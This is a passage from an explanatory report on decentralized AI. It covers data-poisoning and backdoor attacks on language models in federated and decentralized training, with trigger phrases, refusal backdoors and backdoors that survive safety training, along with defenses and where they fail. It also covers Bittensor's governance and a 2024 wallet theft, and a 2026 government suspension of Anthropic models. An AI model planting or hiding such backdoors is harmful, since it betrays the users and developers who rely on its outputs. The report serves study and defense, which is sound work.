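Now suppose the third phone is malicious and its update is 100. The server receives a total of 103 and can't tell which phone was responsible. It can't take a median or run Krum, since both rules need the separate updates. Even norm bounding, the simple defense that worked so well for Shejwalkar and colleagues, becomes difficult, because secure aggregation prevents the server from checking the size of each update. The app on each phone could shrink large updates before hiding them, but an attacker who has broken into the phone can switch that off.

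Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that secure aggregation made their attack easier. Secure aggregation protects participants against a dishonest server, while robust aggregation protects the model against dishonest participants, so each defense depends on the other side being trustworthy. Five of the nine industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues listed don't offer secure aggregation. Their operators could inspect participants' updates, with some loss of privacy.

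A partial defense against malicious phones is possible. In Google's design, described in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), secure aggregation is optional, and the computing resources it needs limit it to hundreds of phones at a time. The server therefore divides the phones into groups, gets the sum of each group's updates without seeing the individual updates, and adds these sums together without secure aggregation. Because it can see the group sums, it could compare them and take their median instead. But with 1,000 phones in ten groups of 100, five malicious phones in five different groups would be enough to corrupt half the sums. If the server could inspect each phone's update separately, a median would tolerate 499 malicious phones.

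A related defense trains several models on overlapping groups of participants and looks for disagreements between them. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) proves that poisoning increases the expected difference between independently trained models. It proposes the method for small language models on devices that are often offline, where tracking each participant's past behavior works badly. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) instead uses more cryptography to combine secure aggregation with a selection rule like Krum's. This could in principle remove the conflict, but Krum's other problems would remain, including its difficulty with honest participants who differ.

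### 250 documents

All these defenses have limits expressed as a share of participants, such as a third, a half or 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) suggests that this can be the wrong measure. The researchers trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase.

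The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, for instance 0.1%. For the largest model in the experiment, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, roughly 600 times as many as the attacker needed. Even if a developer could prove that 99.9% of the data was clean, the attack could therefore still succeed. This protection weakens further as models grow, because the same percentage of a larger dataset allows more poisoned documents.

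A malicious participant in federated learning could therefore look almost entirely honest. If 1,000 participants had each supplied an equal share of the largest model's training text, the 250 documents would make up less than 0.2% of one participant's share. That participant's update would come almost entirely from ordinary text, so a rule that looks for unusual updates might not catch it.

But the experiment did not involve federated learning, where the number might be higher. The server would use the malicious participant's updates only in rounds when it selected that participant, and other participants' updates would dilute them. Souly and colleagues also saw signs that a model has to be trained on poisoned documents in several separate steps before it learns a backdoor.

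The behavior they tested was also narrow. Producing gibberish is easy to learn and does little harm beyond making the model useless for some prompts. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data for a backdoor that switches from English to German, and for one added during fine-tuning (later training on a smaller dataset) that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive realistic safety training, or whether a complex behavior, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in particular situations, would need more documents. Their largest model was also small compared with today's leading ones.

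A guarantee could use a count instead of a percentage. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) works on certifying how many training examples an attacker would have to corrupt to change any part of a model's answer, or to produce a specific harmful answer. A user could compare that number with what an attacker might plausibly manage. In federated learning, the developer would also have to know and limit how many examples each participant can contribute. Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend such a limit for a different reason, as a low-overhead defense against accuracy-reducing data poisoning.

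### Language models with few participants

Groups have begun to train large language models over the internet, on computers owned by many different people. These projects have far fewer participants than the training of a phone keyboard, so the reassuring figures for phones do not apply to them. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that at least 70 participants trained, with an average of 16.9 contributing in each round. A single malicious participant would be about 6% of an average round, some 600 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for model poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues were also reassured about small groups of banks or hospitals, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their systems, but a project that anyone can join has neither protection.

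Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured what one participant can do in a small network without a central server. Sixteen participants fine-tuned copies of a language model, and in each round they exchanged results with their neighbors and averaged what they received. One participant taught its copy to refuse any request that contained a secret word. By the end, the worst-affected honest participant's model refused up to 78% of such requests, compared with 5% without an attacker. Honest participants had passed the backdoor to one another without seeing a poisoned example. Early checks could have missed the backdoor, because it had almost no visible effect in the first twelve rounds.

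Their defense has the neighbors of each participant test its model together. Each neighbor checks how readily the model picks up a refusal from an example, and they reject the model if most find it suspicious. They also share suspicious phrases the model produces, and each neighbor tests these itself. In the main experiment, either test alone missed 8% to 10% of the attacker's updates, but together they missed none. Across the experiments, the defense reduced the backdoor's average success among the attacker's neighbors from between 48% and 63% to at most 2.2%, and it rejected no more than 4.7% of honest updates.

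These are excellent results, but the tests check specifically for refusals, so a backdoor that made a model say something false might get through. The vote also requires an honest majority among every participant's neighbors, which is stricter than an honest majority overall. Two attackers among a participant's four neighbors would break this condition, even though they make up only an eighth of a network of 16. In an open network, one person could run both under different names.

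#### Splitting the model itself

Some projects give each participant only one part of the model, which may not be enough to protect it even though nobody has a complete copy to alter. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) divided a model with one billion parameters into four parts, and a participant who controlled just one of them planted a backdoor. When a prompt contained the trigger word, the share of safe answers fell from 80% to 6%. The backdoor still worked about 60% of the time after further safety training.

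Rules such as the median couldn't have helped, because each part had only one holder and so there was no other copy to compare it with. Comparison would be possible if several participants held copies of the same part. Agora, a system from the company Pluralis Research, works this way, though it synchronizes the copies by averaging them. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributed machines trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. The model was split into seven parts, and each machine held only one.

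Splitting the model makes its weights harder for a participant to steal. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has all of them. But the company's services saved copies of the model during the run, so whoever controlled those services could presumably have put the parts together.

#### Who admits the participants?

Both projects describe themselves as open to anyone, yet both depend on a gatekeeper. In Agora, a single component called the Authorizer admits new machines, checks that they run the approved software and assigns each one to a part of the model. This is a sensible defense against malicious participants, but an attacker who captured the Authorizer could admit any number of their own machines and keep others out.

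Covenant-72B used a validator, a program that scored updates and chose which ones to include. On average, 24.4 participants were active at a time and the validator selected 16.9. It checked whether each update improved the model's predictions on small samples of text. To catch participants who copied someone else's work, it also checked whether the update helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. The system scaled updates according to their median size so that no one could dominate a round by sending a huge one.

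These checks probably catch lazy participants better than malicious ones. A backdoored update can improve predictions on ordinary text as much as an honest one, and the samples are unlikely to contain the trigger. The validator is also worth capturing, because whoever controls it can, without contributing any computing power, decide which participants shape the model.

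## Bittensor: a decentralized AI network and its central switch

Covenant AI trained its Covenant-72B model on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. Many separate parties score the work, and their scores determine who gets paid. But in July 2024, after a thief emptied users' wallets, the foundation that created the network stopped every transaction on it, which no single organization was supposed to be able to do.

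### Scores weighted by stake

Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded Bittensor in 2019 to apply the mechanics of Bitcoin to AI, according to Fortune (2025). Bittensor rewards people for AI work, much as Bitcoin rewards people whose computers process its transactions. The network consists of subnets, each with its own task, such as language modeling, image generation or protein folding. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 subnets in March 2026, each with up to 256 participants, and put the total value of TAO, the network's token, at about $3.4 billion.

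Within a subnet, miners do the work and validators score it. The subnet's owner decides the task and how validators should test the results. The network regularly creates new tokens, called emissions, and gives 41% of each subnet's share to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the owner.

A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, the tokens that the validator and its supporters have locked up behind it. This prevents people from gaining influence just by opening more accounts, but anyone can still buy it, as with votes in a DAO.

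Checking that a computer still stores a file is easy, but honest validators can disagree about how good an AI model's answer is. A dishonest validator can therefore give an accomplice high scores and pass them off as an honest difference of opinion. Bittensor tries to prevent this with a rule described in its *Yuma Consensus*.

1. Each validator gives every miner a weight, which is the share of the reward it thinks the miner deserves.
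2. For each miner, the network finds the highest weight that validators with at least half of the stake support, meaning that they gave the miner that much or more.
3. The network cuts any higher weight down to that level.
4. It multiplies the remaining weights by each validator's stake, adds them up, and pays miners in proportion to their totals.

Suppose a subnet has two miners. Honest validators think the first deserves 90% of the reward and the second 10%. Dishonest validators give the second miner, their accomplice, 100%. The table compares the share of the miners' reward the accomplice would get with its share under a simple average weighted by stake.

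| Dishonest share of stake | Accomplice's reward, simple average | Accomplice's reward, Yuma Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 12% |
| 40% | 46% | 16% |
| 49% | 54% | 18% |
| 51% | 56% | 100% |

The rule works well against a minority, but a coalition that grows from 49% to 51% of the stake goes from 18% of the reward to all of it. With a simple average, those two extra points would hardly change its reward.

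Dishonest validators also lose income. In the example where they hold 40% of the stake, they would get 6% to 14% of the validators' reward, depending on how severely the subnet penalizes them. Participants can stake what they earn, so a dishonest minority should lose influence over time.

This protection weakens when honest validators disagree. In Bittensor's simulations, when validators on the same side gave identical weights, honest participants who held 60% of the stake could keep that share by doing 60% of the useful work. When weights typically varied by 40% around their average, they had to do 73% of the work to keep it. Krum has a similar problem in federated learning.

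### How few wallets make a majority

Control depends on who holds half of the stake, so the number of parties needed to reach half matters. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) examined records from all 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets were enough for a majority. Both researchers work at FLock.io, which develops its own decentralized AI platform, but they used public data that others can check.

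Those percentages somewhat overstate Bittensor's concentration, because most wallets belonged to miners, who need little stake to do their work. Among validators alone, the top 1% held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. Lui and Sun also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of all the shares. Ten equal holders would score 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. The median for validators was 0.06, the same as for about 17 equal holders, nine of whom would have a majority. That is still very few for a network with more than 100,000 wallets, and one person may own several wallets.

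Lui and Sun also concluded that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality. The correlation between validators' stake and rewards was 0.80 to 0.95, while the correlation between miners' "trust" scores and rewards was only 0.10 to 0.30. The finding about miners is less convincing because Bittensor defines a miner's trust score as the share of its weight that remains after the network cuts excessive weights. A miner whom every validator considers mediocre can have a perfect trust score, so a weak correlation doesn't show that bad work paid well.

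Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile to make a majority harder to assemble. In their data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. Large holders could evade the cap by splitting their stake among several wallets, as they can to defeat quadratic voting, but the limited number of places in each subnet would make this harder than in a DAO.

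The figures may also be out of date, because Bittensor changed how it values subnets on February 13, 2025, the day after the data end. In a more recent sign of concentration, one company, Yuma, had more than $200 million staked by September 2026, according to Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*. That is nearly 9% of the total value of TAO in April.

### The theft and the halt

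The July 2024 thief needed no stake. According to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024), the Opentensor Foundation, which created Bittensor, traced the theft to a malicious version of the project's own software package. People use the package to manage their wallets and connect to the network. The malicious version looked genuine but sent users' secret keys to the attacker. Anyone who downloaded it from PyPI between May 22 and May 29 and then used it to move or stake tokens was probably exposed.

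The attacker used leaked PyPI credentials, according to *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), an account by Manifold, a company that works on Bittensor. The attacker uploaded the package as version 6.12.2 shortly before the foundation released its own version 6.12.2. The foundation's upload seems to have failed, and Manifold thinks a long blockchain upgrade that day may have hidden the error message. Users of XZ Utils and LiteLLM were exposed in much the same way, through a package they had good reason to trust.

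The attacker then waited almost six weeks before starting to empty wallets at 7:06 p.m. UTC on July 2. The foundation noticed unusual transfers at 7:26, and at 7:41 it put the machines that run the blockchain behind a firewall so nobody could send a transaction. The Block reported a loss of about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million.

Protos' *ZachXBT cracks Railgun privacy to expose Bittensor hacker* later put the total at $28 million, taken from 32 holders. This larger figure probably includes earlier thefts, because ZachXBT, the investigator behind it, had described the July 2 thefts as "additional". The losses have since led to a federal lawsuit (Fox Rothschild's *Bittensor Hackers, Accused of Stealing over $28 Million, Face Federal Lawsuit*).

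Large validators were among the victims. They had separate wallets and stakes but relied on the same package, which an attacker could replace with one set of leaked credentials. The scoring rule didn't protect them, because it depends on honest holders having most of the stake and can't stop a thief from taking their keys.

The foundation told users that it had "fully halted transactions on-chain", according to The Block's *Bittensor halts network after reported security attack on wallets*. Web3 is Going Just Great's *Bittensor wallets drained* contrasted this unilateral decision with a promise on the project's website that "no single entity is a sole authority". The halt was probably still the right decision, because the attacker held working keys and the foundation didn't yet know how they had been stolen or which users they belonged to. But it also stopped every honest user's payments,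 and The Block reported that the chain had been inactive for about 35 hours at the time of publication.

A smaller group had already limited the damage. TAO holders can move tokens to Ethereum through a bridge, a service that locks them on one blockchain and issues substitutes on another. The attacker got 3,000 TAO across. At 7:31, ten minutes before the halt, Manifold and the bridge's operators shut the bridge down. The attacker didn't notice and sent another 10,000 TAO, almost a third of the reported loss, to it after it had stopped paying out. Manifold attributed its success mostly to being in the right place at the right time.

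### Who controls the chain

The foundation could act this quickly because Bittensor's scoring system is separate from the system that runs its blockchain. According to Bittensor's *Chain consensus*, only approved machines may add blocks of transactions and declare them final. Holding TAO doesn't entitle anyone to run one. Changing the blockchain's software requires another kind of permission, so in mid-2026 the network had four separate kinds of control.

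| Power | Who held it in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Scoring miners | Validators, by stake |
| Owning a subnet | The founder of the subnet, or a challenger who has locked up enough of its tokens |
| Adding and finalizing blocks | Machines on an approved list |
| Changing the software and the approved list | Three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation |

Any two of the three keyholders, known as the Triumvirate, can act. Bittensor's roadmap of February 2026 described them as trusted developers the foundation had appointed, and called the project "operationally centralized". The 50% threshold protects against validators, but it would not stop two keyholders, or an attacker who captured two keys, from rewriting the scoring rule.

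This arrangement has fewer formal checks than an earlier one. At first a single key controlled everything. Bittensor then introduced a Senate of large validators, and an attacker would have needed both a majority of the Senate and a member of the Triumvirate. The developers have since removed the Senate from the software. Bittensor's *Governance* states that "there is no on-chain voting today". BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) reported that governance had moved to the blockchain in February, leaving no central party able to override decisions, but the project's documentation contradicts this.

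The developers are working on a replacement. Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, last updated in August 2026, a change would need approval from two of the three Triumvirate members. It would then take effect automatically after a delay of one to two days, unless at least 51% of a group of up to 32 large validators and subnet owners voted against it during that time.

The reviewers would have a real veto, but it would be hard to use. If the 51% refers to all 32 reviewers, 17 of them would have to notice a bad proposal and vote against it within two days. They would also have little power over the Triumvirate. In the February version, the validators and the subnet owners could each replace one of its members every six months. The August version uses the same procedure for appointments as for other changes, so two members would apparently have to approve their own removal. The plan adds no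 check until people fill the reviewers' seats.

Steeves has said that decentralized governance will arrive before the end of 2026, and that several organizations will soon run the machines that add blocks, according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search*. The aim is to make the chain harder to control and shut down. In 2024, though, users benefited because one organization could shut down the chain in 15 minutes. Finalizing a block takes more than two thirds of the approved machines' voting weight, so if independent organizations ran them, operators with about a third of the weight would have to agree to a halt. A separate power to pause the chain, which expires after a day or two, could preserve some of the speed of a centralized shutdown without letting anyone rewrite the software.

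Dividing a central service can also make it slower. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) built several systems to divide or monitor the trusted provider that manages AI agents' identities and permissions. The most secure version handled about 1% as many common requests as the original.

#### One package, with better checks

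Bittensor's software has become more centralized in one respect since the 2024 theft. In July 2026 the developers merged three packages into one and moved it into a single repository with the blockchain's code and the documentation (Arbos, 2026, *The V431 Upgrade*). Someone who captured that repository could reach more of the network than the 2024 thief could.

The same release added safeguards that would have helped in 2024. Users can now sign every transaction on a hardware wallet, so the package never handles their key. The device refuses to sign anything it can't interpret, which protects against blind signing. When the Triumvirate approves an upgrade, the system checks that the members have signed exactly the file the automated build produced. This makes it harder to swap in another file, but it doesn't show that the built file is safe.

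### The dispute with Covenant AI

On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, wrote that the promise that no single entity controls the network "is a lie", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). He accused Steeves of controlling the Triumvirate and changing the network whenever he liked. Dare also listed four actions against Covenant, and Steeves answered each the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

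| Dare's accusation | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| He suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets | He can't suspend emissions, and only sold some of the subnets' tokens because the subnets weren't running |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its own channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the power |
| He deprecated Covenant's infrastructure | He wasn't sure what this meant |
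| He timed large token sales to put pressure on the company | The sales were under 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams |

Both accounts of the emissions could be partly true. Since December 2025, a subnet's emissions had depended on how much TAO flowed into or out of it, so anyone who sold its tokens reduced its income. Steeves said he had no privilege that other holders lacked. But a founder who holds many more tokens than other people, and whose sales they watch, can put pressure on a subnet without any special permission.

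Steeves did not respond to the accusation that he controls the Triumvirate. The project's documentation supports part of Dare's case, since one foundation appointed all three keyholders and nobody outside it could veto their decisions. That doesn't prove Steeves directs them. BlockEden.xyz reports that he had moved to an ordinary participant's role in February.

Covenant's departure also cost other TAO holders money. TAO fell 15% within two hours, from $338 to a low of $285, and later to about $262. BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain infrastructure, reports that Dare's team sold about 37,000 TAO, worth about $10.2 million. Some users criticized the team for leaving without warning its community.

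#### Making subnets contestable

Within hours of the announcement, Steeves promised to tie subnet ownership to long-term commitment. The July upgrade did this with a measure called conviction. Participants lock up a subnet's own tokens, and their conviction grows over time. If a subnet is more than a year old and its participants' total conviction exceeds 10% of its tokens, whoever has the most conviction becomes its owner and receives the owner's share of emissions.

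Ownership is therefore openly for sale, but slowly. For someone who locks up L tokens indefinitely, conviction after t days is about

L × (1 − e^(−t/43))

Tokens locked up by a subnet's owner count in full immediately. If the owner has locked up 8% of the subnet's tokens and a challenger locks up 12%, the challenger needs 47 days to overtake the owner. The owner can see this coming and immediately lock up more. At March prices, 12% of an average subnet's tokens cost about $1.3 million, not counting the price increase the purchase itself would cause.

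BonkDAO's buyer acquired the votes in two days and began selling them within an hour of the result. Under Bittensor's rule, the buyer's tokens would have counted for little at first, and the buyer could not have sold them so soon because they would have been locked. Even under the default lock, which releases tokens gradually, about 37% remain locked after 130 days.

The rule lets participants remove an owner who has lost interest, without asking a founder to step in. They still depend on the Triumvirate, because whoever governs the chain can change how quickly conviction grows and locked tokens become available.

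### Three projects, one attacker

The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance also promotes decentralized AI, but through several separate organizations. In September 2026, one attacker stole about $2.25 million from three of its projects, Fetch.ai, NuNet and SingularityNET, in one day. White reports in *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects* that the thefts involved sixteen wallets across the three projects, which suggests the attacker had extensive access to all their systems. Almost $290,000 came from a payroll contract. The attacker also created new tokens without permission, which earned the attacker little but crashed the tokens' prices.

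White doesn't identify what, if anything, the three projects had in common. They may have shared a supplier, an employee or a set of credentials, or the attacker may have broken into each project separately. Nothing in the account suggests that the attacker altered an AI model. But anyone who had counted the projects as three independent holders would have overestimated how hard it was to compromise them all.

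## The 2026 order on Anthropic's models, and the case for many copies

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company switched off its two most capable models for every customer in the world. Anthropic controlled every copy, so one order to one company was enough, without anyone having to buy votes, deceive signers or steal a key. People who held their own copies could not have been cut off this way, which makes the episode the best recent evidence for distributing AI.

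### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organizations that defend computer systems.

The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. It threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg News report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off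 everyone's access to both models, including Americans', but kept its older models online.

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to approved organizations. These were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan (2026),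 in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

The two sides still disagree about whether the order was justified. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the method could make a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but the government did not publish evidence to settle the matter.

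The process had few checks. Rozenshtein says the department most likely used a type of letter that imposes a license requirement on one company immediately, without public notice or comment. The department had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. It is also unclear whether the law applied. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a question to a model over the internet never receives its weights, so calling this an export is "a considerable stretch".

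#### Was it capture?

The order looks like regulation, because the government gained no power to change how the models behave or to use them for itself. There are some grounds for suspicion, though they don't prove an improper motive. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The defense secretary publicly celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

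Whatever the motive, a government can use its power to block something to gain influence, much as a DAO's veto holder can. If it can switch off a company's main product, it can ask for a say in the next one. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown could hinder the sale.

Anthropic had also used its control to launch Fable 5 with hidden limits on the model's help with developing advanced language models. After researchers objected, the company made the limits visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Konwinski cites this episode and objects less to the decision than to the company's assumption that the decision was its to make.

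### What an open model would have changed

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9 and a thousand organizations had downloaded them by June 12, the department could still have ordered Anthropic to stop distributing the model. But those organizations, and anyone they gave a copy to, could have kept using it. To stop them, the government would have had to find each one, and many would have been outside its jurisdiction.

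American law has mostly not restricted the export of model weights that are already public. A January 2025 rule on exporting weights excluded them, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, and the Trump administration later rescinded the whole rule. The general export regulations also exempt software that is already widely available.

Published models also weaken an order against a closed one. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether open-weight models still in unrestricted use had the same capability (the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). If Anthropic's tests are right, at least one did, so switching off Fable 5 did not keep that capability from anyone. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* concludes that an export control can provide "friction and time" but not safety. It also concedes that the open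 models released around then had not been shown to equal Mythos 5. The added time is valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems, so restricting a model may still make sense when it has abilities that no published model has.

Customers can protect their access without holding a copy by using several suppliers. Many of Fable 5's users could switch to an older Anthropic model or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But one government can restrict several suppliers at once. Sobhan reports that OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners the same month at the US government's request. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power over access as a "kill switch" and called for the European Union to secure its own AI. A downloaded copy on a European server would protect European customers more than a contract with a second American company.

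### What open weights leave concentrated

#### The next version

A downloaded model doesn't improve by itself. Its publisher decides whether to release a successor and what to train it on, and a government can stop the publisher from releasing one. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the US and Chinese governments had both signaled that they planned to rein in open-weight models. China was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover them.

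Many users depend on those decisions. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, up from less than 2% in late 2024. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models, so the share elsewhere is probably lower. If Beijing banned further releases, everyone with a copy would still have a working model, but it might be far behind the best closed models within a year or so.

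#### The computers

The strongest open models are also too large for most people to run. Marin, an open research project, is training a model with 535 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights would take up 1,070 gigabytes, so holding them in memory would take 14 data-center chips with 80 gigabytes each. At the rental price Cruz gives in *Orion-100B*, $1.25 per chip per hour, one running copy would cost about $150,000 a year. A university could afford that, but few individuals could, and serving millions of people would take many copies.

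Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that publishing weights doesn't remove every point of control. Anyone who wants to run a strong model on a large scale still needs specialized chips, which are mostly in large data centers, and a government can give orders to the data centers' owners.

Shared suppliers can undo much of the protection that many copies provide. Suppose 100 organizations offer the same open model to the public, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying an order to stop. The chance that all 100 stop is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. If they all rent their chips from the same three cloud companies, and each of those independently has a 90% chance of obeying an order to cut them off, that chance rises to 0.9³, or about 73%.

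### Training without a single owner

If volunteers could train the strongest models together, people would no longer need a publisher's permission to get the next version. Kryś and colleagues call this "decentralised training", in which many parties contribute computers and nobody coordinates them centrally. They use "distributed training" for a run that one organization spreads over several of its own sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, which leaves that organization in control.

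Both depend on newer training methods that let each participant take many steps alone and then send a compressed summary. In ordinary training, chips exchange their results after every step, which requires extremely fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years. Covenant-72B's participants took 30 steps between exchanges and compressed each message by a factor of 146, as Lidin and colleagues report, so they sent about 4,400 times less data.

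Large companies can use these methods too. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that a ten-gigawatt network of sites could train a model using 100 times as much computation as xAI used for Grok 4. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to adopt any useful improvement quickly and stay ahead. The research that makes volunteer training possible may therefore also help the companies that volunteers want to challenge.

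#### How far behind is it?

Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI completed in March 2026, is the largest finished decentralized training run known as of late 2026. A common estimate of the arithmetic operations in a training run is 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the words or word fragments in the training text. For Covenant-72B, that gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 5 × 10²³. The table uses the same formula for the other open projects. For Marin's model, it counts only the 23 billion parameters used for each token.

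| Model | Source of the computing | Operations | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B (a two-day test) | 48 rented chips in five US data centers | 7 × 10²⁰ | 1/720 |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer chips | 3 × 10²² | 1/18 |
| Covenant-72B | At least 70 participants with data-center chips | 5 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Marin's 535B model (planned total) | A gift from one foundation | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5 times |
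| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 times |
| Mythos 5 (a guess) | Anthropic and its suppliers | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2,700 times |

Epoch AI estimated the figure for Grok 4, which it called the largest known run. The figure for Mythos 5 is much less certain. It comes from *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, which says only that a run of this size is "probably" Mythos 5.

Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of questions correctly on a broad test of knowledge, slightly more than Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released in 2023. Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with open models, but the test results support his judgment.

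Decentralized runs have been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for leading ones. If both trends continued, the gap would close in five or six years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can collect enough chips this decade. It does see room for growth, because its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

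Some of the more optimistic forecasts come from people with money at stake. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that the price of the token for the Bittensor subnet behind Covenant-72B surged after the announcement. Token holders profit when others expect decentralized training to catch up, so their predictions deserve less weight than the published model, which anyone can test. Cruz also develops a training system on Bittensor, and stresses that Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B. But Orion-100B was trained on only a thousandth as much text, and outsiders could not yet join the run.

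#### Who could still stop it

Cruz has a fair criticism of Covenant-72B, however. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, so almost nobody could join, although the project was formally open to everyone. The participants also exchanged their updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, so an order to Cloudflare could have halted the training, at least until they moved to another service.

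Openness doesn't guarantee independence either. Marin publishes its code, experiments and training logs, but its largest run relies on computing donated by the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The foundation could decline to support the next model, though it can't take back what Marin has already published. Konwinski, who wants a public research commons, admits that even a well-funded one would not match the budgets of the largest companies.

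Kryś and colleagues argue that if such projects succeed, collectively owned models could protect individuals and countries from depending on a few companies. They add that hospitals, carmakers and others might contribute private data they would never give to a central developer, and that keeping data in its own country could make international projects easier.

They also describe two problems for governments. A large training run is harder to find when it is spread among many small contributors than when it is in one data center, so rules that apply above a certain amount of computing become harder to enforce. And if participants coordinated directly with each other, governments would have no obvious party to hold responsible or order to stop. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training project was fully decentralized. Covenant-72B doesn't seem to be fully decentralized either, since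 it depended on Cloudflare and on a validator that chose whose updates to include.

### Access is not control

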